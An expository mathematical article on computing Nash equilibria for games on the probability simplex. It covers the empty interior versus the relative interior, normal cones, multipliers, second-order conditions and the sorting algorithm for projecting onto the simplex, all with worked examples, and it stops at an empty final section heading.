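# Finding equilibria of games on the probability simplex and other sets with no interior: projection and boundary-following methods

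## Games whose strategies lie on a probability simplex

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each choose an action, and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. In the simplest kind of game, the normal-form game, each player has a finite list of actions, all players choose simultaneously, and a table gives the players' results for every combination of actions.

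Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, player 1 pays player 2 one penny; if they differ, player 2 pays player 1. The payoff matrix A lists what player 1 pays.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

One matrix is enough, because whatever one player loses the other wins. Games with this property are zero-sum. Player 1 wants the entry to come out small and player 2 wants it large. (Many authors let the row player collect instead, which changes nothing but signs.)

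If both players commit to a side of the coin, one of them loses and would rather have chosen the other side. So a sensible player chooses at random. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. With n actions it is a vector x whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and the set of all such vectors is the probability simplex, Δₙ. For two actions the simplex is a line segment, for three a triangle, for four a tetrahedron. When player 1 plays x and player 2 independently plays y, player 1 pays on average

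f(x, y) = xᵀAy = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

In matching pennies, if player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (x\*, y\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all mixed strategies x and y.

In matching pennies the equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. Against a fair coin every choice of one's own has the same average result, zero, so there is nothing to gain. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way with three actions. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The loser pays the winner one penny, and nobody pays if both choose the same action. The payoff matrix, with the actions in the order rock, paper, scissors, therefore has 1 wherever player 2's action beats player 1's, −1 wherever player 1's action wins, and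 0 on the diagonal. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3.

Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same average payment, the value of the game, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. A player can have many equilibrium strategies. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example. One player collects 1 when two coins match and 0 when they differ, but the paying player can also choose a third option and pay 1/4 regardless. The most the collector can guarantee is an average of 1/4, and every mix that plays heads with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees it. The collector's equilibrium strategies therefore fill half of the segment of mixed strategies.

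An algorithm rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so one needs a measure of how far off it is. In a zero-sum game the usual measure is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by best responses:

gap(x, y) = maxⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ − minᵢ (Ay)ᵢ.

The maximum is what player 1 would lose if player 2 played the best response to x, and the minimum is what player 1 would lose by playing the best response to y. Checking single actions is enough, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and can't beat the best of them. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors player 1 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while player 2 plays all three equally often. Player 2 could gain 1/4 per round by always playing paper, and player 1 could gain nothing by switching, so the gap, which is the sum of these gains, is 1/4. The gap is zero exactly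 at equilibrium, and it can be computed without knowing the equilibrium. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) uses the same sum, called NashConv, for games with any number of players.

### Gradient steps and the variational inequality

The gradient of player 1's cost with respect to x is Ay, whose i-th entry is the average cost of action i against y. Player 2's cost is −f, with gradient −Aᵀx. Stacking the two gives the game gradient,

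ω(z) = (Ay, −Aᵀx), where z = (x, y).

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest method built on it. Player 1 steps down its gradient of f while player 2 steps up, which in one line is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − γ ω(zₖ),

with γ a small step size. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, write it in this form for any smooth f, with ω = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf).

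On a simplex, this update can produce vectors that are not probabilities. For example, in one coin game player 1 pays 1 on a match and 0 otherwise. This is matching pennies with 1 added to every entry and the result halved, so the players' incentives are the same. From x = (0.8, 0.2) and y = (0.5, 0.5) with γ = 0.1, one step gives x = (0.75, 0.15) and y = (0.58, 0.52), which sum to 0.9 and 1.1. In matching pennies itself, the sums stay at 1 because the rows and columns of the payoff matrix sum to zero, but GDA can still make a probability negative. From x = (0, 1) and y = (0.6, 0.4), the same step size gives x = (−0.02, 1.02). The usual fix is to project, which means replacing the result with the nearest point of the feasible set.

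Constraints also change what it means to have arrived. Without them, an equilibrium is a point where ω vanishes. With them, the right condition is a variational inequality. In the form that Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, use, a profile z\* in the feasible set Z is a Nash equilibrium of a normal-form game if and only if

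⟨ω(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in Z,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the ordinary inner product. In words: from z\*, no move towards another feasible point lowers the players' costs to first order. To get from here to Nash equilibrium, pick a z that differs from z\* in one player's strategy only. All the other terms drop out, and what remains is the change in that player's average cost, exactly, because the cost is linear in the player's own probabilities. The inequality therefore rules out every profitable solo deviation. Conversely, if no player can gain alone, each player's term is non-negative and so is the sum. When costs are not convex in a player's own strategy, the inequality excludes first-order gains and nothing stronger.

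The same expression also gives the gap, which Lazarsfeld and colleagues define at any point z as the largest value of ⟨ω(z), z − z′⟩ over feasible z′. In a two-player zero-sum game, ⟨ω(z), z⟩ = xᵀAy − yᵀAᵀx = 0, so the gap is the maximum of −⟨ω(z), z′⟩ over z′, which is the duality gap.

Sign conventions vary between papers. In *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) use a map F that points the way players want to move, so their F is −ω and their inequality is reversed. They recall that a solution always exists when F is continuous and the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded. They also note that F must be zero at a solution in the interior of the set, but need not be zero at one on the boundary.

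In the coin game that pays 1 or 0, the equilibrium is two fair coins, and ω there is (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2). The inequality still holds, since the entries of x − x\* sum to zero and so do those of y − y\*. Because ω is not zero, the equilibrium must be on the boundary by the rule just given. It is on the boundary, even though it looks like the middle of the set because every probability is as far from zero as possible.

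### A set with no interior

A point is in the interior of a set if the set contains a ball of positive radius around it, where the ball has the full dimension of the surrounding space. The boundary of a closed set consists of the points in the set that are not in its interior.

For two actions, the simplex is the segment in the plane from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding a small δ > 0 to both coordinates of its midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives a point only δ√2 away whose coordinates sum to 1 + 2δ, so it is off the segment. Every disc around the midpoint therefore contains points off the segment. The same argument applies to every point of the segment, so they are all boundary points and the interior is empty. With n actions, adding δ to all n coordinates gives the same result.

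This is not what people usually mean by the edge of the strategy set, so geometers use a second notion of interior for such cases. The affine hull of a set is the smallest flat (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue) that contains it. The relative interior consists of the points around which some small ball, restricted to that flat, stays in the set. PlanetMath's *relative interior* gives the example of a unit square in three-dimensional space. The square's interior is empty because any ball around one of its points extends above and below the square, but its relative interior is the square without its edges. For a solid cube, the interior and relative interior are the same.

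The two-action simplex is a segment whose affine hull is the whole line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and whose relative interior is the segment without its endpoints. The relative interior of Δₙ consists of the strategies that give every action positive probability, and the relative boundary consists of those with at least one zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix is in the relative interior, and a flat disc of radius 1/√6 (about 0.41) centered on it fits within the simplex. Every non-empty convex set has a non-empty relative interior, including all the strategy sets considered here.

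Authors often don't distinguish between the interior and the relative interior. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) uses Int(Δₙ) for "the interior of the probability simplex", which is literally the empty set. A human reader supplies the missing word "relative" without noticing.

A box or a disc needs no such care, because each has both interior and boundary points. In the square of all (p, q) with both numbers between 0 and 1, the interior is the set of points where both are strictly between 0 and 1. In a disc, it is everything inside the rim. Gupta and colleagues test their constrained method on a disc of radius 5. The algorithm's path runs through the interior, hits the rim, follows it for a while, and then comes back inside to the equilibrium.

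Simplices are far from the only sets without an interior. Any linear equation that all feasible points satisfy has this effect.

- **Products of simplices.** The profiles of a game with several players form one simplex per player, and each brings its own equation. For matching pennies this is a two-dimensional square sitting in four-dimensional space, and for rock-paper-scissors a four-dimensional set in six dimensions. *The fixed-point bundle method over product-of-simplex domains arising from game equilibria* (2026) treats the variational inequality on exactly such products.
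- **Sequential games such as poker.** A compact way to describe a strategy is to list the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves. Suppose a player can bet or check, and after checking may have to call or fold. The probabilities of "bet" and "check" sum to 1, and those of "check, then call" and "check, then fold" sum to the probability of "check". That makes four numbers and two equations.
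- **Flows in a network.** Anagnostides and colleagues mention flow-conservation constraints in routing. What enters a junction must leave it, which is one equation per junction.

### Dropping a coordinate

Leaving out the last probability, which is 1 minus the sum of the others, gives the simplex an interior. A two-action strategy becomes a single number p between 0 and 1, and the three-action simplex becomes the triangle of pairs (x₁, x₂) with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which has an interior in the plane. Moon uses this map to define the interior and boundary of sets of strategies. Matching pennies becomes the function (2p − 1)(2q − 1) on the unit square, with game gradient (4q − 2, 2 − 4p), which is zero only at the equilibrium. The coin game that pays 1 or 0 becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), with game gradient (2q − 1, 1 − 2p). This gradient is also zero at two fair coins, although the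 four-coordinate version of the same game has gradient (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2) there.

Whether the interior is empty therefore depends on the coordinates rather than the game, and changing the coordinates does not change the equilibria. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) similarly shows that a linear payoff on such a flat set can have several representations in the surrounding space, all of which give the same equilibrium conditions.

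Dropping a coordinate does, however, change the steps an algorithm takes. Suppose player 2 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/3, 8/15 and 2/15. Then rock costs player 1 an average of 0.4 per round, while paper and scissors each cost −0.2. With the scissors coordinate dropped, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves 0.06 of probability from rock to scissors. With the paper coordinate dropped, the same step moves 0.06 from rock to paper. In the full three coordinates, the step takes 0.04 from rock and splits it evenly between paper and scissors, as their equal costs would suggest. Dropping a coordinate preserves which points are inside but distorts distances, and gradient steps depend on distances. Coordinates that preserve distances within the flat reproduce the even split, but one has to choose them deliberately.

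Proofs can depend on coordinates too. One step in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) requires the feasible set to contain a ball of radius 1, so that from any point one can move a distance of 1 along any given direction, either forwards or backwards. On a simplex in its full coordinates, no two strategies differ along the direction with all entries equal, so the step fails until one rewrites the set in other coordinates.

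Many methods are affected more directly because they explicitly test whether a point is in the interior of the feasible set. The constrained algorithm of Gupta and colleagues does this at each iteration and applies one update in the interior and another on the boundary. It requires the set to be convex, and a simplex is convex. But if the test is applied literally to mixed strategies in the usual coordinates, it classifies every point as boundary, even when both players choose between two actions with equal probability, so the interior update never runs. How does a gradient method behave when it uses only its boundary update, and does it still find an equilibrium?

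## When a point of the simplex is an equilibrium

A method that only runs its boundary update needs a test to distinguish an equilibrium from a point it should leave. The variational inequality ⟨ω(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 is one such test, but it must hold for every feasible z. Rewriting it in terms of the directions in which the players can move from z\* gives a test that can be done by hand.

### Tangent and normal cones

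Take a single player at the point x of a closed convex strategy set C. The tangent cone T(x) collects the directions in which the player can go. On a flat-sided set such as a simplex, a direction d belongs to T(x) exactly when x + td is still in C for some small t > 0. (On a curved set one also includes the limits of such directions.) The normal cone collects the vectors that make no acute angle with any of them:

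N(x) = { v : v · (x′ − x) ≤ 0 for every x′ in C }.

Multiply the variational inequality by −1 and it reads ⟨−ω(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible z. That is the definition of the normal cone at z\*, so the equilibrium condition becomes

−ω(z\*) ∈ N(z\*).

Here −ω is the direction in which the players want to move. When each player has a separate strategy set, the normal cone of the joint strategy set is the product of the players' normal cones, so the condition can be checked separately for each player. Rockafellar (2017), in *Variational Analysis of Nash Equilibrium*, defines a "variational" equilibrium by this player-by-player condition, and notes that it coincides with Nash equilibrium when every player's cost is convex in that player's own strategy, as it is in a normal-form game.

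For the simplex, the tangent cone consists of the directions whose entries sum to zero and are non-negative wherever x is zero. To find the normal cone, try the simplest moves, which shift probability from one action to another. Let v be in N(x). If actions i and j both have positive probability, the player can shift probability either way between them, which forces vᵢ = vⱼ. Call this common value a. If action k has probability zero, the player can only shift probability towards it, which forces vₖ ≤ a. These conditions are also enough, since for any tangent direction d

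v · d = a Σᵢ dᵢ + Σₖ (vₖ − a) dₖ ≤ 0,

where the second sum runs over the unused actions. The first term is zero, and each term of the second multiplies a non-positive number by a non-negative one. So, as *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* also has it, the normal cone at x is the set of vectors that equal some constant a on the actions in use and are at most a elsewhere. Equivalently, v is a multiple of the all-ones vector **1** plus non-positive entries on the zero-probability actions.

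For the player who pays xᵀAy, the relevant part of −ω is −Ay, so the condition requires that all the actions in use cost the same and that no unused action costs less. For the player who collects xᵀAy, the relevant part is Aᵀx, so all the actions in use must earn the same and no unused action can earn more.

These conditions give the range of equilibria in Moon's coin game, where the payer can also choose a flat payment of 1/4. If the collector plays heads with probability q, the payer's three options cost q, 1 − q and 1/4, so the flat payment is a best response when 1/4 ≤ q ≤ 3/4. Against the flat payment, the collector earns 1/4 from either heads or tails, so any q satisfies the collector's condition.

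At a strategy that uses s of the n actions, the normal cone has dimension n − s + 1, so it is a line at a fully mixed strategy and has full dimension at a pure one. At a pure equilibrium where every alternative is strictly worse, −ω lies in the interior of the cone, and a small enough change in the opponent's strategy leaves it there. At a fully mixed equilibrium, almost any change in the opponent's strategy moves −ω off the line. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* contains a theorem to this effect for games in which a population's shares play the role of probabilities. It tests whether an equilibrium strategy stays a best response when the players evaluate payoffs at a slightly wrong state. When payoffs are linear in the state, only strict pure equilibria pass, outside an exceptional set of games, and rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium that passes. For a gradient method,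 this means that if one player is slightly off a mixed equilibrium, the gradient usually pushes the other player off it too.

### Gradients that do not vanish

At a fully mixed equilibrium, the normal cone is the line of multiples of **1**. *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (2025) uses this as its definition, calling a fully mixed profile an equilibrium when each player's vector of payoffs per action is a multiple of **1**. The multiple need not be zero. Gemp (2024), in *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition*, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with 1 added to every payoff. The equilibrium is still the even mix, but each player's gradient there is (1, 1, 1).

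Adding a constant c to every entry of A changes the payer's gradient from Ay to Ay + c**1**, because the entries of y sum to 1. The shift is entirely along the normal line, and it changes no comparison between actions. The part of a gradient that matters to the player is therefore what remains after subtracting its mean,

Πg = g − (mean of g) **1**,

which is the projection of g onto the directions that sum to zero. This is the tangent-space gradient. In the coin game that pays 1 or 0, the gradient (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2) at two fair coins becomes (0, 0, 0, 0) once each player's mean is gone. A stopping rule that waits for ω itself to become small would never stop there, and whether it stops in a given game depends on a constant that has no effect on play.

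*Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (2020) subtracts the game's value v from every entry of the payoff matrix, which gives a game with value zero. If the original game has a fully mixed equilibrium, then its equilibria, including any on the relative boundary, are exactly the pairs of mixed strategies with Ay = 0 and Aᵀx = 0, where A is the shifted payoff matrix. This holds because each player's fully mixed equilibrium strategy must be a best response to every equilibrium strategy of the other player. Finding an equilibrium then means finding, for each player, a point where a linear subspace intersects a simplex.

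When strategies are not quite an equilibrium, the size of the tangent-space gradient limits how much a player can gain by changing strategy. If g is the gradient of the player's payoff, moving from x to another strategy x′ gains g · (x′ − x), which equals Πg · (x′ − x) because the entries of x′ − x sum to zero. Two points of a simplex are at most √2 apart, so the gain is at most √2 ‖Πg‖. Gemp and colleagues prove this bound for any payoff that is concave in the player's own strategy, and they build a loss function on it. When player 1 plays (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in rock-paper-scissors, player 2's payoffs are 0, 1/4 and −1/4. Then ‖Πg‖ is about 0.35 and the bound is 1/2, twice the 1/4 that player 2 can actually gain.

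On the relative boundary the bound can be useless. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating against a defector gives a payoff of 0 and defecting gives 1, mutual defection is an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by deviating. But the tangent-space gradient there is (−1/2, 1/2) and the bound is 1. The gradient points towards more defection, which would need a probability above 1. So a zero tangent-space gradient identifies equilibrium strategies in the relative interior, but on a face one also has to check which moves are feasible.

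### A boundary with one normal: the disc

A disc is a simple example of how a boundary affects a gradient, because each point on the rim has only one constraint gradient, which points directly away from the center. Suppose two players each choose one coordinate of a point in the disc of radius 5 around the origin. At the rim point (3, 4), the outward unit normal is n = (0.6, 0.8). The normal cone is the ray of non-negative multiples of n, and the tangent cone is the half-plane of directions d with n · d ≤ 0.

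Suppose first that −ω = (−1, −1). Then n · (−ω) = −1.4, so −ω points into the interior and the constraint does not affect a small step along it.

If −ω = (−1, 2), its inner product with n = (0.6, 0.8) is 1, and −ω points outward at an angle. The rim blocks the outward part, 1 · n = (0.6, 0.8), and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), so the players slide along the rim. The point is not an equilibrium because player 1 wants a smaller first coordinate and nothing prevents it.

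When −ω = (1.2, 1.6) = 2n, removing the outward part leaves the zero vector, so the point is stationary. In the experiment of Gupta and colleagues, the path on the disc followed the rim without stopping because −ω was never parallel to n along that stretch.

The split into a blocked part and a sliding part works for every closed convex set. *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks* (2017) recalls that any vector v is the sum of a piece in the tangent cone and a piece in the normal cone, and that the tangent piece is the direction the point moves after a very small step along v and a projection back onto the set. A point is therefore stationary exactly when the tangent piece of −ω is zero. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, define a first-order Nash equilibrium as a profile that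 a projected gradient step leaves unchanged. The step size does not affect which points are equilibria, since multiplying −ω by a positive number cannot move it into or out of the normal cone. It does affect the usual measure of error for approximate equilibria, which is the distance moved in one projected step.

Unlike the simplex, the disc is a joint constraint, so what one player can do depends on the other. Suppose −ω = (2, 1) at (3, 4). With player 2 fixed at 4, player 1 cannot go above 3, and with player 1 fixed at 3, player 2 cannot go above 4. Neither can improve alone, so this is a generalized Nash equilibrium, the version of the concept for shared constraints. But (2, 1) isn't parallel to the normal (0.6, 0.8), so the pair would slide along the rim to a different point. For shared constraints, −ω ∈ N(z) is therefore sufficient to first order but not necessary. In a product of simplices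 it is also necessary, because the players' feasible sets are independent.

### The same test on a face of the simplex

When a player with three actions plays x = (0.7, 0.3, 0), the third action is unused and two constraints hold with equality. The constraint that probabilities sum to 1 has gradient (1, 1, 1), and −ω can include any positive or negative multiple of it. The constraint x₃ ≥ 0 has outward gradient (0, 0, −1), and −ω can include only non-negative multiples of it. The sums of these allowed multiples form a half-plane, the normal cone.

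The projection d of v = −ω onto the tangent cone has entries dᵢ = vᵢ − a for the actions in use and dₖ = max(vₖ − a, 0) for the unused ones, where a is the level that makes the entries of d sum to zero. An action in use gains probability if its payoff vᵢ is above a and loses probability if it is below, and an unused action enters only if its payoff is above a.

| −ω | Level a | Tangent part (the move) | Normal part (blocked) |
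|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |
| (1, 2, 3) | 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

With payoffs (1, 2, 0) and no probability on action 3, the player moves along the edge by shifting probability from action 1 to action 2. Subtracting the mean of all three payoffs would give the direction (0, 1, −1), which would make action 3's probability negative.

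With payoffs (1, 2, 3), the third action is best, and the player moves from the edge into the relative interior of the triangle. A step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second action's payoff equals the level, so its probability stays the same.

When −ω = (1, 1, 0), the player is at a best response because the two actions in use have equal payoffs and the third has a lower payoff. But (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the two constraint gradients and is not parallel to either, so the disc's rule (stop when −ω is parallel to the constraint gradient) would miss this equilibrium. On a simplex, −ω must be compared with a cone whose shape depends on which probabilities are zero, rather than with a single ray as on a disc.

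A box is an intermediate case. The lemma that Soleymani and colleagues use for boxes lets one check each coordinate separately. The payoff derivative must be zero if the coordinate is strictly between its limits and must point outward if it is at a limit. On a simplex, one cannot check coordinates separately because probability added to one action has to come from another, so only differences between payoffs matter.

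### Multipliers and constraint qualifications

Textbooks on optimization usually state the same condition with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on the constraint gradients that add up to −ω. On the simplex,

−ω = a**1** − μ, with μₖ ≥ 0 for every k and μₖ = 0 wherever xₖ > 0.

The multiplier a is the payoff that all the actions in use share, and μₖ is how far action k falls short of it.

This works only if the formulas that describe the set produce the right normal cone, and some formulas don't. The equation (Σxᵢ − 1)² = 0 describes the same flat as Σxᵢ = 1, but its gradient is zero at every point of the flat, so no multiplier on it can supply the term a**1**. A constraint qualification is a condition on the formulas that rules out such failures. *A Lagrange Multiplier Expression Method for Bilevel Polynomial Optimization* (2020) lists the standard ones. The strongest requires the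 gradients of all constraints that hold with equality at the point to be linearly independent, which makes the multipliers unique. The simplex, written in the ordinary way, satisfies this condition everywhere because at least one action always has positive probability, so **1** is never a linear combination of the gradients for the unused actions.

Slater's condition is easier to check. It requires one feasible point where every inequality is strict, while the linear equations only have to hold. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) uses the same notion, called strict feasibility, for any set of the form Ax = b, x ≥ 0. On the simplex, the even mix satisfies the condition, as does every other point of the relative interior. The simplex's empty interior doesn't matter as long as we keep the constraint that the coordinates sum to 1 as an equation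 and don't split it into two inequalities.

Software that accepts only inequalities requires replacing the equation Σxᵢ = 1 with Σxᵢ ≤ 1 and Σxᵢ ≥ 1. The set does not change, but no point satisfies both inequalities strictly, and the single multiplier a becomes a difference a⁺ − a⁻ of two non-negative ones. At (0.7, 0.3, 0) with −ω = (1, 1, 0), where a = 1, the pairs (a⁺, a⁻) = (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1001, 1000) all work. By Gauvin's 1977 theorem, which *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) applies to a problem over the simplex, the multipliers form a non-empty bounded set exactly when the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition holds. That condition requires one direction that strictly loosens every tight inequality at once, and no direction makes the total both smaller and larger. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) shows that the multipliers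 are unbounded along combinations of constraint gradients that cancel, which here means equal weights on the two inequalities. In algorithms that track multipliers, the multipliers can then drift without bound. Algorithms that need a strictly feasible starting point cannot be used, because no such point exists.

Strict feasibility can fail even when the equations are left unchanged, for instance when an extra rule forces an action's probability to be zero. Facial reduction fixes this by finding the smallest face that contains the feasible set and restating the problem there. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* shows that at least one equation is then redundant and can be removed.

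### When a player's cost is not convex

In a normal-form game, the first-order condition is sufficient for an equilibrium, but not in every game on a simplex. Suppose a player divides one unit of budget between two projects with increasing returns and earns x₁² + x₂². At the even split, the gradient of the payoff is (1, 1), a multiple of **1**, so −ω is in the normal cone and the first-order condition holds. But the player earns 1/2 there, the lowest payoff available, and would earn 1 by putting everything into either project.

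Rockafellar calls such points variational equilibria, Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, call them quasi-Nash equilibria, and Soleymani and colleagues call them first-order Nash equilibria. Rockafellar defends this weaker notion by arguing that even with computers, we can often only find points that satisfy necessary conditions for a minimum, so it is odd to demand a global minimum from every player. According to Arefizadeh and Nedić, a quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if each player's cost satisfies a condition of Polyak-Łojasiewicz type, which roughly means that the cost is near its minimum wherever its gradient is small.

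In general one has to look at second derivatives, and only along certain directions. If a feasible direction raises the player's cost to first order, curvature cannot make a small move along it profitable. The directions left to check form the critical cone, the part of the tangent cone that is perpendicular to the player's gradient:

K(x) = { d ∈ T(x) : ∇ₓf · d = 0 }.

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the player's cost in the player's own strategy. For d in K(x), a small step t along d changes the cost by about ½t² dᵀHd. So at a local Nash equilibrium, dᵀHd ≥ 0 for every d in K(x). If, for each player, dᵀHd > 0 for every non-zero d in K(x), the profile is a strict local Nash equilibrium. *Stability for Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2024) quotes the textbook form of this sufficient condition. The mixed derivatives between players don't appear in these conditions because each player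 deviates alone, but they affect whether other equilibria lie nearby. For that question, *Newton Methods in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2024) puts a condition on the full game Jacobian over the product of the players' critical cones.

In the budget example, the cost is −x₁² − x₂². At the even split, the critical cone contains every multiple of d = (1, −1), and dᵀHd = −4, so the point fails the second-order condition. At (1, 0), −ω = (2, 0) and the only feasible direction is (−1, 1), along which the cost increases at rate 2. The critical cone therefore contains only the zero vector, and (1, 0) is a strict local equilibrium strategy whatever the curvature. The same holds for any pure strategy when every alternative is strictly worse to first order.

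Gupta and colleagues use only a first-order condition at the boundary. They count a boundary point z\* as a strict local equilibrium if ⟨ω(z\*), z − z\*⟩ > 0 for all other nearby feasible z, and as a non-strict one if the expression can also be zero. The non-strict condition is too weak, because at the even split of the budget the expression is zero for every move, yet the point is not an equilibrium. This matters a good deal on a simplex in its usual coordinates, where every point is a boundary point and no second-order check would ever apply.

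Even the strict half can fail on a curved set. Let a player choose a point (u, w) in the unit disc at cost −u − cw². At (1, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), so every other point of the disc has a higher cost to first order. But moving by a small angle θ along the rim changes the cost by about (1/2 − c)θ², so the cost falls if c > 1/2. The 1/2 comes from the curvature of the rim, which a second-order condition on a curved set has to include. Rockafellar gives the general condition, in which the curvature term drops out when the set is polyhedral, as a simplex is.

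Because the simplex is flat, the second-order condition in its relative interior also concerns only directions whose components sum to zero. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) gives the standard condition for unconstrained games, which requires ω = 0 and H positive definite in all directions. Both requirements are too strict on a simplex. For example, a player with two actions and cost −x₁x₂ does best at the even split, where the cost reaches its minimum of −1/4. The gradient there is (−1/2, −1/2), which is not zero. H is positive along (1, −1) but negative along (1, 1), so a test on the full matrix would reject the point because of a direction in which the player cannot move.

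Ties on the relative boundary need extra care because they enlarge K. At (0.7, 0.3, 0) with −ω = (1, 1, 0), the third action is strictly worse and K contains only multiples of (1, −1, 0). With −ω = (1, 1, 1), the third action ties and K is the whole tangent cone, which is one-sided because the third probability can only increase. Rockafellar's strong second-order condition requires positive curvature on the smallest subspace containing K, which in the tied case is every direction that sums to zero. On polyhedral sets, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a player's local optimum to persist and move at a bounded rate under small changes in the cost. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for all players jointly, including their multipliers, and treats the simpler case without ties separately.

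## Projecting a point back onto the simplex

A gradient method can avoid the interior test altogether by projecting after every step, because the projection onto a simplex uses the same formula everywhere. Suppose a player at x = (0.7, 0.3, 0) has payoffs (2, 2, −1) for the three actions and takes a gradient step of size 0.1. The step ends at

v = (0.9, 0.5, −0.1).

The entries of v sum to 1.3, so v is off the plane where probabilities sum to 1. Its third entry is negative, so the step has also gone past the face x₃ = 0. Subtracting the mean from the payoffs before stepping fixes only the sum. The step then ends at (0.8, 0.4, −0.2), which is on the plane but still past the face.

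The nearest point of the simplex to v is (0.7, 0.3, 0), where the player started. The player should stay there, because the two actions in use earn the same and the third earns less. Subtracting the excess of 0.3 evenly, setting negative entries to zero and rescaling the rest moves the player instead. These steps give (0.8, 0.4, −0.2), then (0.8, 0.4, 0), then (0.667, 0.333, 0). If the payoffs stay the same and the player repeats this procedure, the gap between the first two probabilities shrinks by a factor of 1.2 per step, and the strategy approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0). This can move the player away from an equilibrium in which the opponent's strategy is a best response only to the 0.7/0.3 mix.

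### Deriving the formula

Write P(v) for the feasible point nearest to v. A feasible point p is the nearest one exactly when

(v − p) · (w − p) ≤ 0 for every feasible w.

This holds because moving from p a fraction t of the way towards w changes the squared distance to v by −2t (v − p) · (w − p) + t²‖w − p‖². If the inner product were positive, a small enough t > 0 would give a point closer to v than p. If it is never positive, setting t = 1 shows that no w is closer to v than p.

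The condition places v − p in the normal cone at p, so there is a constant τ with vᵢ − pᵢ = τ wherever pᵢ > 0 and vₖ ≤ τ wherever pₖ = 0. One formula covers both cases:

pᵢ = max(vᵢ − τ, 0).

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, derive the same formula using Lagrange multipliers and interpret it geometrically. The entries of v are points on a number line, and they all shift by the same amount until the positive ones sum to 1.

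Exactly one τ makes the entries of P(v) sum to 1, because φ(t) = Σᵢ max(vᵢ − t, 0) decreases strictly until t reaches the largest entry of v and is zero from there on. For v = (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), φ(t) = 1.4 − 2t when t is between −0.1 and 0.5, so τ = 0.2 and P(v) = (0.7, 0.3, 0).

The standard algorithm finds τ by sorting:

1. Sort v in decreasing order, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ.
2. For each j, compute θⱼ = (u₁ + … + uⱼ − 1)/j. This is the right threshold if exactly the j largest entries stay positive.
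3. Find ρ, the largest j with uⱼ > θⱼ, and set τ = θ_ρ.
4. Return max(vᵢ − τ, 0) for each i.

| j | uⱼ | Sum of the j largest | θⱼ | uⱼ > θⱼ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | no |

Step 3 finds the right ρ because the test passes for every j up to the true number of positive entries and fails for every larger j. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang prove this by rewriting j(uⱼ − θⱼ) in terms of τ. If ρ is the true number of positive entries, then for j ≤ ρ the expression equals j(uⱼ − τ) plus the sum of uᵢ − τ over i from j + 1 to ρ, and every term is positive. For j > ρ it equals ρ(uⱼ − τ) plus the sum of uⱼ − uᵢ over i from ρ + 1 to j, and no term is positive.

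### Faster ways to find the threshold

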